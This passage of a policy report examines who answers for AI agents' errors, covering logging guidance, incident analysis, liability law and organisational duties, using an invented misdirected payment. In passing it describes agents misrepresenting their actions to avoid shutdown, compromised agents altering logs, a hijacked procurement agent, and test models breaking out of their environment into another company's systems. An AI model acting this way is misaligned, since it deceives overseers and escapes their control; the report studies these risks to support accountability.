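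"Visibility" concerns what people can notice while an agent is working. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them, so malicious behaviour or a hallucination may pass unnoticed. Agents also carry out many actions through tools, which may run outside the part of the system that the deployer monitors. A compromised agent could use such a tool to steal data, and a faulty tool could leak data accidentally. The deployer might then have no record of the harmful event, even if the log of its own system is complete.

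### Recommendations that would help an inquiry

The part of the guidance on best practices lists only four recommendations under "Accountability", and all four concern records. Other recommendations that would help an inquiry appear in the lists on third-party components, isolation and human approval. The agencies address each part of the guidance to particular readers. They use "developers" to mean the people who build agents, whether or not they trained the model, and "operators" to mean the people who deploy them.

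| Recommendation | Main readers | What an investigator could learn about the invented $48,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Log agents' actions and decisions by default | Agent developers and vendors | What each agent did, even if nobody at the deployer had thought to turn logging on |
| Keep unified audit logs of exchanges between agents | Agent developers and vendors | How the account number passed from the retrieval agent to the payment agent |
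| Require agents to reference their sources | Agent developers and vendors | Whether the account number came from the supplier database |
| Use interpretability tools | Agent developers and vendors | Possibly, why no agent questioned an old bank record |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Vendors and deployers | Whether she can rule out that the agents altered the evidence |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves them | Vendors and deployers | Whether anyone tried to remove evidence, and who allowed it |
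| Record each grant of authority, with an expiry time | Agent developers and vendors | Who allowed the payment agent to send money, and whether that permission was still valid |
| Have designers or operators decide when an action needs approval | Vendors and deployers | Who chose the rule that sent 200 requests to one clerk |

A unified log would not cover everything, but it would probably help most because it directly addresses the fragmentation in the agencies' payment scenario. The agencies also want organisations to log each tool use and its results in a form that people can read. These entries would show that the database returned the old account, but the reason the database was out of date would be in the tool provider's own records.

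The references an agent writes can be wrong. The agencies separately recommend that logs record which tools the system used and what information it retrieved. These logs are better evidence because ordinary software can record the information at the moment of retrieval, without relying on the model's description.

Interpretability tools, which help people understand how a model reaches its outputs, are the least certain item in the table. The agencies name no tool and set no standard for a good enough explanation. Elsewhere they make the more modest suggestion of flagging cases where an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour. Such a flag can alert an investigator to a problem even if nobody can find the cause.

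Another of the agencies' scenarios shows why logs need protection. A company gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. If the agent had no write access to the logs, the second request would fail. If a person had to approve the deletion, the request would become evidence, provided the reviewer was someone other than the insider.

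If an agent decided which payments were risky enough to show to a clerk, the clerk would never see the ones it wrongly judged safe. When a designer or operator sets the rule, as the guidance recommends, a manager or a court can ask that person to justify it.

The agencies raise the problem of log volume but do not resolve it. They advise organisations to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and to use "storage-efficient logging methods" to keep the logs manageable. They do not specify what an organisation may safely leave out. CISA later addressed the general problem in advice to American federal agencies. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants them to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens. A company with payment agents could run a similar test by choosing an old payment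 at random and asking its staff to reconstruct it.

### How the other risks can mislead an investigator

Even a complete, untampered log can be misleading. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the procurement agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, because someone without authority gets a trusted program to act for them.

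The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They correctly record that the procurement agent approved the payments, but they don't show where the instruction came from. An investigator who relied on them might conclude that the agent had malfunctioned, or that the manager who configured it had wanted the payments to go through. Preventing changes to the logs would make no difference here, but narrowing the agent's permissions would limit what an attacker could do through it.

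The other categories of risk can also make an agent's records misleading. In a scenario about configuration, an attacker compromises one component of a customer support agent, but the agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. Its log might show a valid permission for an action that nobody had approved. Under behaviour risks, the agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, so its report is weak evidence. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

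Structural risks can direct attention to the wrong agent. If a retrieval agent passes on a false record and a payment agent acts on it, the payment agent made the visible mistake but may have handled its input as its designers intended. A compromised agent can also alter logs and spread a harmful plan to other agents, and the agencies warn that such coordinated misbehaviour is difficult to attribute. Better logging software alone would therefore leave much of a deployer's accountability problem unsolved.

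### Who should answer for errors

In all this advice, the agencies treat accountability mainly as traceability. NSA summarises the risk as opacity that makes accountability hard to trace and complicates auditing and compliance. Traceability is only part of accountability as Bovens defines it. Good logs would help a company give an account of what happened, but the agencies don't specify who must give it, who may demand it or what should follow if it is inadequate. They also don't discuss whether an outsider, such as the unpaid supplier, should be able to see the logs.

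Two one-line recommendations concern assigning responsibility. In a list about governance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. In a list about human approval, they advise organisations to clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors and adverse outcomes. They do not suggest which role should take this on, how to choose between candidates, or what minimum information or authority the chosen person would need. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call explicit accountability an essential prerequisite for using agents.

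The cyber security agencies have good reasons to be brief. They come from five countries with different laws on negligence, employment and contracts, and their expertise is in protecting systems. They also want organisations to manage agents within their existing security and governance arrangements, which CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* describes as the agencies' central message. A hospital and a power company might reasonably choose different people to answer for an agent. Without a reliable record, any assignment of blame would be partly guesswork, so it makes sense to work on the record first.

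But the agencies could have offered a method for dividing duties within an organisation, as Singapore's framework does, without giving legal advice. They suggest the roles of "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" for agents, but no comparable roles for the people who would have to explain a failure.

The recommendations are also brief enough to allow bad assignments of responsibility. The company in the invoice case could follow the recommendation to assign responsibility clearly by making whoever approves a payment responsible for any error in it, but this would make the clerk a moral crumple zone. The recommendation's placement in a list about human reviewers might even encourage this reading. The advice to define legal accountability in a policy could also mislead, because a company can use internal policy to decide which employee answers to its managers, but not to decide what it owes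 outsiders.

The agencies divide some of the preventive work by addressing each part of the document to particular readers, but they address the advice on deploying and operating agents to vendors and operators together. In the invoice case, the vendor and the deployer might each assume that the other had protected the logs, which would leave an active responsibility gap.

An appendix on basic precautions comes closer to giving someone a duty. It advises organisations to include only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts, including any processes that a component may trigger. An owner who followed this advice would have to ask how often the tool provider checked its bank records. Taken literally, though, the standard would exclude language models, since the agencies warn that complex models can behave in ways even their creators did not foresee. The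 agencies also don't define "owner".

### Investigating causes with CAST

The agencies recommend investigating security incidents with a method called Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). They argue that the risks of agent systems often come from interactions between models, people, tools and data, so examining each component separately is not enough.

CAST grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems. Its premise is that an accident can happen without any part breaking, because the controls meant to keep the system safe were inadequate. Investigators first establish what was lost and what happened. They then map who or what was supposed to control each part of the system, from the software up to senior managers and sometimes regulators. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information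 it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses that affected the whole system, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed, and recommend improvements.

In the invoice case, investigators using CAST would ask what the approval screen displayed, who decided how many requests one clerk should handle, and whether any manager could tell that the clerk was rushing. They would also ask the vendor what the agents were supposed to do with old records, and the tool provider how it expected to learn that a supplier had changed banks. An ordinary inquiry might end by blaming the clerk, but investigators using CAST would not name a culprit.

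A related method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies the same kind of map before anything has gone wrong, even to a system that has not been built. A version called STPA-Sec covers security. The company's staff could have asked when an approved payment would still go to the wrong place, and might have noticed that neither the payment agent nor the clerk could detect an outdated account.

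CAST suits failures with several contributing causes and offers some protection against scapegoating. People may speak more openly to an investigator who isn't looking for someone to punish. But the supplier still wants to be paid, and a court or a manager deciding on consequences may have to judge who was at fault. CAST can only inform that judgement. It also requires investigators to establish what each party was supposed to do, and an organisation that followed the detailed advice on logs but wrote only a vague policy on responsibility would have trouble telling them. The agencies give no example of CAST being used on a failure involving AI agents, so its value here rests on its record in other fields.

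### Later statements

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI models under test had broken out of their testing environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its statement repeated the advice to log and audit agents' actions, set approval points for riskier activities and make agents' actions reversible. It called for "accountability mechanisms" but did not describe any or assign roles. It also advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding, which was less strict than the joint guidance's advice to use agents only for lower-risk purposes.

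In a November alert, CISA warned that AI agents let attackers work faster and reach more targets with familiar techniques (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The alert concerns defence against attackers' agents, so it has little bearing on who is accountable for an organisation's own agents.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an October document from NIST (the American standards institute), NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices. They are written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though some may also apply to deployers. The document calls these systems "super intelligence", which Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the term the US government now prefers.

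The practices include collecting and keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and to work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives, once they know the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The joint guidance in May did not specify an outside audience for an account or the level of management that should make such decisions. The October practices address both in part, but they are voluntary, so they do not create the obligation that Bovens requires.

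The October document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. The original invoice case probably would not, because the agents did what the employee asked and the clerk approved the payment. The variant in which the payment agent enters a different account number after the clerk's approval probably would. The hijacked procurement agent would not, because the definition excludes actions that result from instructions, including an attacker's. An organisation would therefore have to trace where an instruction came from to tell what kind of incident it had.

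## What the law already assigns

Someone harmed by an AI agent can try to sue a person or company behind it. A court can require the defendant to answer, which the agencies that wrote the joint guidance cannot do. American law offers four main routes: negligence, product liability, vicarious liability and the law of agency. Several legislatures have added statutes.

In the hypothetical invoice case, the supplier may need none of these. It has a contract with the deployer, and a company that pays the wrong account normally still owes the debt. The supplier can claim its $48,000 without showing that anyone was careless or finding out what the agents did. The deployer then has to recover the money from whoever holds the old account, or find someone else to bear the loss. Its contracts with the vendor and the tool provider will largely determine whether it can pass the loss on to them. Someone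 with no contract, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot, has to rely on the general law.

### Negligence

Negligence is the default route to liability. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. Software developers' two main duties are to make reliable software and to give users adequate instructions. A deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim. For example, a hospital owes its patients competent care whether or not it uses an AI agent to provide that care.

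American judges often decide whether someone was careless with a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 goes to an outdated account, at an average loss of $48,000. The expected loss is $4.80 per payment, or $960 for a day with 200 payments. If a program that caught these errors cost $100 a day, a deployer that did without it would look negligent. With a new agent, however, nobody may know the probability.

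Courts also consider industry standards and guidance from policymakers, as Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a European policy brief, points out. The joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners could therefore matter in court even though it is voluntary.

A defendant in a negligence case is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could foresee. Many scholars expect negligence law to struggle with agents because nobody can foresee everything an agent will do. Herbosch replies that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. A company that lets agents send money can foresee that some of it will go to the wrong account, even if it cannot predict when or why. This condition is much weaker than the one Matthias set for moral responsibility, so a judge could find someone liable in many cases where Matthias would see a responsibility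 gap.

Causation is harder to prove. It may be unclear whether more careful testing would have prevented a particular error, and the victim rarely has the records that would help settle the matter. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice law. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, a court can award the patient the total harm multiplied by the probability that the failure caused it. Someone would still have to estimate that probability. If the estimate were that a better approval screen would have given the clerk a 40% chance of catching the error, the vendor's share would be 40% of $48,000, or $19,200.

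Sometimes a court could infer fault from the circumstances alone, without examining the software. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. Fault is less clear in the invoice case, because it might lie in the agents, the database or the clerk's working conditions.

Negligence law also protects people's money less than their bodies and belongings. American law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Office agents are likely to cause many losses of this kind, such as missed payments, mistaken orders and lost job opportunities. A stranger who loses money this way may have no claim, however careless the company was.

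### Product liability

Product liability can be stricter, because a claimant does not always have to prove that anyone was careless. She must still show that the agent is a product, that the defendant sold it, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her harm. Courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects, and an agent that a company runs on its own servers for a fee looks more like a service. Herbosch nevertheless expects American courts to treat agents as products.

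Liability then depends largely on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect arises in production, such as a crack in one bottle of a batch, and the maker is strictly liable for it, meaning liable even without fault. A design defect affects every copy, and the claimant typically has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is much like proving negligence. Most of a model's errors result from its training, so courts would usually treat them as design defects. Herbosch proposes treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would help victims, but it fits the category poorly, since bad data affects every copy of a model just as a bad design does.

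A claimant can also argue that the maker failed to warn users of a danger. If the vendor in the invoice case knew that its agents ignored the age of bank records, it should have told the deployer. In a June 2026 overview, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that claimants might call an agent's design defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. The invoice system did require approval, so the deployer would have to argue that the screen made the approval worthless. Even a good argument might not help, because American product liability law does not cover purely economic loss. The deployer would probably have to rely on its contract.

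### Vicarious liability and the law of agency

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a legal wrong and was doing the employer's work at the time. If the clerk's carelessness amounted to a legal wrong, the deployer would be liable for it. The doctrine does not readily cover the payment agent, because only a legal person can commit a legal wrong. A court could extend the doctrine by analogy, but it would have to decide what counts as carelessness in software.

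When one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, the law of agency largely determines which of the agent's deals bind the principal. Someone who wants to enforce a deal can show that the agent had either actual authority, which comes from the principal's instructions and whatever they reasonably imply, or apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent may act. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting its benefits.

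*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The instruction leaves the choice of courier to the agent. If the agent spends $150, it has exceeded its authority and may owe the principal $50. An AI agent could make the same mistake, but nobody could collect the $50 from it.

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software cannot give legal consent. A legal agent must also be loyal to the principal and faces penalties for disloyalty. An AI shopping agent might find the same item at $425 and $450 and buy the more expensive one because the agent's vendor has a deal with the seller. Riedl and Desai observe that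 a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The software has no such duty, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

Courts can still hold a deployer to what its software tells people. A business that puts an AI agent on its website gives customers reason to believe the agent's statements are the company's own, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information. An AI vendor, as a company, can also be a legal agent, and in *Mobley v. Workday* an American court let a claim proceed on that theory.

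The law is less clear when a consumer's own agent does the buying. Riedl and Desai mention an agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The seller could reasonably assume that the customer had agreed to the price, although the customer might never have seen it. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the law unsettled on when such an agent binds its user and whether the user has agreed to terms that only the agent has read.

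### California's ban on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A bill, AB 316, added this rule to state law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

The statute changes less than it might seem to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending, reported no examples of defendants successfully using the defence and noted that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text addresses this concern by expressly preserving the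 other defences.

The law firm Baker Botts says that AB 316 does not create strict liability. The firm expects the remaining defences to become more important, which gives companies a reason to keep records of their testing, monitoring and human oversight. It adds that the statute covers the whole supply chain, so even a deployer with little insight into how the model worked cannot blame the AI's autonomy.

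In the invoice case, AB 316 would cover the developer, the vendor and the deployer, and arguably the clerk, who used the agents. It would not obviously cover the tool provider, whose database may contain no AI. The deployer could still argue that the tool provider's outdated record caused the loss. The vendor could argue that it had no reason to expect one clerk to review 200 payments in a day, and the developer could argue that everyone else was more at fault. The statute does not rank these arguments or divide the $48,000 loss among the companies. It also creates no new duty of care, so the limits on claims for purely economic loss remain.

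Courts will also have to separate the argument that AB 316 bans from a very similar one that it allows. In the variant where the payment agent switches accounts after the clerk's approval, the vendor cannot argue that the agent did this autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A competent lawyer would make the second argument. Herbosch's point about categories of harm is a better response to it than AB 316 is, because a wrong payment is a foreseeable kind of mistake for a payment agent.

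### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software as a product and the developers of AI systems as manufacturers, so claimants will not have to argue over whether an agent is a physical thing. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A summary chart, *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, lists other changes, including cover for lost or corrupted data and the removal of a €500 threshold and a ceiling on liability.

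Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older agents remain under the old rules unless a substantial modification makes them count as new products. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Claimants will sue under those national laws, so a country that misses the deadline could delay the benefits for its residents.

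The directive would not help the supplier in the invoice case, because it compensates only natural persons and the supplier is a company. A self-employed supplier could not claim either, since a missed payment is not an injury, damage to property or a loss of data. A person would have a better claim if an agent had destroyed their family photographs.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law after recent incidents involving agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's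 executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the EU's AI Act deals adequately with the risks of autonomous agents.

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not entitle victims to compensation. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. EU legislators postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

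The invoice system would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list does not include payments between companies. If it did count, the deployer would have trouble defending its treatment of the clerk. A clerk so rushed, and possibly unable to see how old the bank record is, lacks the support the Act requires. This requirement offers some protection against moral crumple zones, but it does not determine who is accountable when a well-supported overseer misses an error.

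### Naming the responsible party in advance

The UK Parliament decided who must answer for self-driving cars before they became common on British roads. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs official authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must accept responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences that result from how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. In 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

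The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the car's insurer to compensate the victim and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist therefore does not have to work out whether a sensor or the software failed.

Interface would apply the same principle to AI agents, using five levels of autonomy. Users keep most of the liability at the lowest two levels. Liability begins to move to developers and integrators at the middle levels, and developers and providers bear more of it at the highest level because users have little control.

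Responsibility is easier to assign for self-driving cars than for general-purpose agents. Driving is one task, traffic law provides a standard for judging it, and a regulator can test a car before authorising it. Each car also has a registration number and an insurer, and a person hands over control at a definite moment. A general-purpose agent might write an email and later move money, using tools and permissions that the customer chose. In the invoice case, the agents selected the account but a clerk approved the payment, so it is hard to say who was in control.

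Tying liability to autonomy levels could also reward deployers for removing oversight. A deployer that removed its approval checkpoint would make its agents more autonomous. If that alone shifted liability to the vendor, the deployer would save the clerk's wages and avoid liability for the resulting harm. A car's manufacturer largely determines how autonomous the car is, but deployers often make this choice for agents, and a rule for agents would have to account for that.

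### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch believes that negligence and product liability law can deal with today's agents with some targeted changes. He criticises what he calls technological exceptionalism, the assumption that each new technology needs its own legal regime. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defends a similar approach using the law of agency. It argues that nobody can anticipate every complication, so the law should develop as cases arise.

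In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) instead treat agency law as a list of problems to prevent through technical design. They argue that software engineers can prevent many of these problems more reliably than the threat of penalties prevents human misconduct. An AI agent often acts through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that another program will accept. A bank could set up its API to reject any request from a payment agent to transfer more than a certain amount. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes.

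This is good advice for preventing errors, but courts deal with the errors that still happen. An API that checked whether the account belonged to the supplier might have let the $48,000 through, because the supplier had once used that account, and someone would still have to bear the loss.

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer can use settings that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers with such hidden influence "shadow principals". In her view, they fall outside the existing categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

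Liability is also harder to assign when a task involves agents from several companies. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan considers a task that one company's agent passes to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. The software chooses this combination while running, and no person approves it. Product liability law has rules for components, but they assume that the maker of the finished product knew which parts it would contain. Courts could hold the companies jointly liable, but the claimant would need evidence of what each agent contributed, and most such systems do not record it.

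Srinivasan also argues that vicarious liability fails because nobody authorised the particular action. This overstates the requirement, since employers are often liable for acts they never authorised if the employee was doing the job. She makes a stronger point about evidence, where she wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable link from each agent to its developer. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. That would give the victim someone to sue at the outset and leave the developer, which has better access to the records, to pursue the others.

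Herbosch agrees with these critics more than his defence of existing law suggests. He accepts that current law gives companies too little incentive to make AI safe. He also argues that people who never chose to deal with an AI system should have a claim against both its developer and its deployer. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether judges can make the necessary changes and how long victims should have to wait for them.

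People also disagree about whether companies should be liable without fault. A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes making whoever runs a model responsible for everything it does, even if another company trained it. This would make it easier to decide whom to sue but leave the developer of a faulty model with little liability. Herbosch prefers strict liability for developers of highly complex systems and a more flexible standard for deployers, who would have to take more care the more they know about an agent's limits. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

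Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their most advanced models. A company that finds a danger may be creating evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

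A 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, could make some of the missing evidence available. It would require consumer agents to operate under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user, and to keep records of their actions. These records would help a court establish what the user had permitted.

### Agents without owners

All of these routes require a defendant the victim can identify. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. They took the idea from medieval English animal law, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), which gives examples of each category.

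| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountable owner** | *Pomeranian:* New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses false legal advice | *Pit bull:* a system that helps a hospital prioritise emergency patients |
| **No accountable owner** | *Fox:* an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified | *Wolf:* a network of agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

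The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull is responsible for the harm it does, but pit bulls need closer regulation. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The agents in the invoice case would therefore probably count as pit bulls. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, while an online shop might let agents browse but not buy.

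The framework is less helpful for deciding whether an agent really has no owner. Weinstock describes agents that keep running after their original task has ended, which he compares to stray dogs, and chains with so many layers that nobody can connect the last agent to a person. But somebody started these agents, and better records might reveal who. Farrar presents the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but an escaped pit bull seems a closer comparison, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and California has sued the company over the attack.

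If an agent truly had no owner, a victim would have nobody to sue. Weinstock suggests that the law might then need to grant AI systems a form of legal personhood, which he also calls "incorporation", so that they could sue and be sued. An AI system might also acquire legal status by running a company, as in the A-corp proposal. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* discusses work by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the legal system may be more prepared for AI agents than many people believe. Either kind of legal person would still need assets to pay a judgment.

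Legislators could also give agents legal duties without giving them rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends this idea, building on a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions. A court cannot easily decide whether an agent broke the law if the law imposes no duties on it. Such duties might also make vicarious liability easier to apply, because an agent could then commit a wrong for which its deployer would be liable.

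The main objection to full personhood is that companies could use it to avoid paying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that might let those who profited from AI escape liability for its consequences. If the payment agent were a legal person, the deployer might tell the supplier to sue the agent. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the deployer liable as well, but then the supplier would gain little from the agent's personhood.

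Personhood would therefore be most useful for wolves, but a wolf has little reason to register, buy insurance or appear in court. Weinstock answers that real wolves became domesticated because villagers fed the ones that behaved well. Banks and shops could similarly deal only with agents that accepted human rules, if they could tell which agents did.

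## How organisations assign responsibility before deployment

An organisation can decide who will be accountable for an agent before deploying it, while that person can still prevent harm. Courts usually consider liability after someone has suffered a loss.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) was an early argument that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. The aim is to ensure that someone has an incentive to take precautions.

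Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of assigning responsibility with an invented shopping agent. A user asks the agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warn that the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

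OpenAI's paper "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls for society to agree on good practices for each party, so that after a harm people can check who departed from them. The paper offers no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and it sometimes leaves the division of work open. For example, it assigns the job of thoroughly assessing whether an agent suits a task to either the company that builds and runs the agent or its user. If a duty can fall on either party, each may assume that the other has carried it out.

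The joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners tells organisations to assign responsibility clearly, but does not specify who should hold it. Singapore's IMDA is more specific in its framework for agents, which it published in January 2026 and updated to version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

### Singapore's division of duties

In "Make humans meaningfully accountable", one of the framework's four parts, IMDA suggests how an organisation might divide the work among four groups. Leaders, such as board members and department heads, decide what the organisation will use agents for and which data the agents may access. They also set up risk management and a route for escalating problems. Product teams design, build and test the agents, monitor them after launch and teach people to use them. Security teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the system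 to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the organisation's policies and report faults promptly.

In the invented invoice case, leaders would have decided whether agents should pay suppliers at all, and the product team would have tested what the agents did with an outdated bank record. The clerk probably counts as a user, which IMDA defines as someone who uses an agent's output in their work, and so would have to attend training and report faults. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject an agent's proposal, but it does not make any of the four groups responsible for giving reviewers enough time. No group is clearly responsible for the supplier database either. IMDA presents the division as an illustration because organisations differ, and a company that copied it unchanged would still have to assign these responsibilities.

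IMDA also wants organisations to tell users which human to contact if an agent malfunctions or makes a decision they dislike. The unpaid supplier would need the same contact details, even though it is not a user of the payment agents.

### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own limits. A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. The reviewer might edit a complicated plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it, and the organisation can require a written reason for a high-risk action. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

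IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions. A company that followed IMDA's advice literally would send every payment to a person for approval, which is why the clerk received 200 requests in a day. Because reviewers tire, as IMDA recognises, someone has to decide which actions they should review.

Dayos, a business software company with headquarters in Singapore, describes how it decided what an agent could do with internal IT requests. Before deployment, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections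 between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

The scoring method is sensible, but the scores depend on judgement. Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then someone may have read a confidential file. Whoever assigns the tiers should therefore be able to justify each one.

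Tencent, the Chinese technology company, reduces the number of approval requests from its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by letting some approvals last. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. If a later command looks suspicious, the software asks again. But someone who gives lasting approval becomes answerable for actions they will never see.

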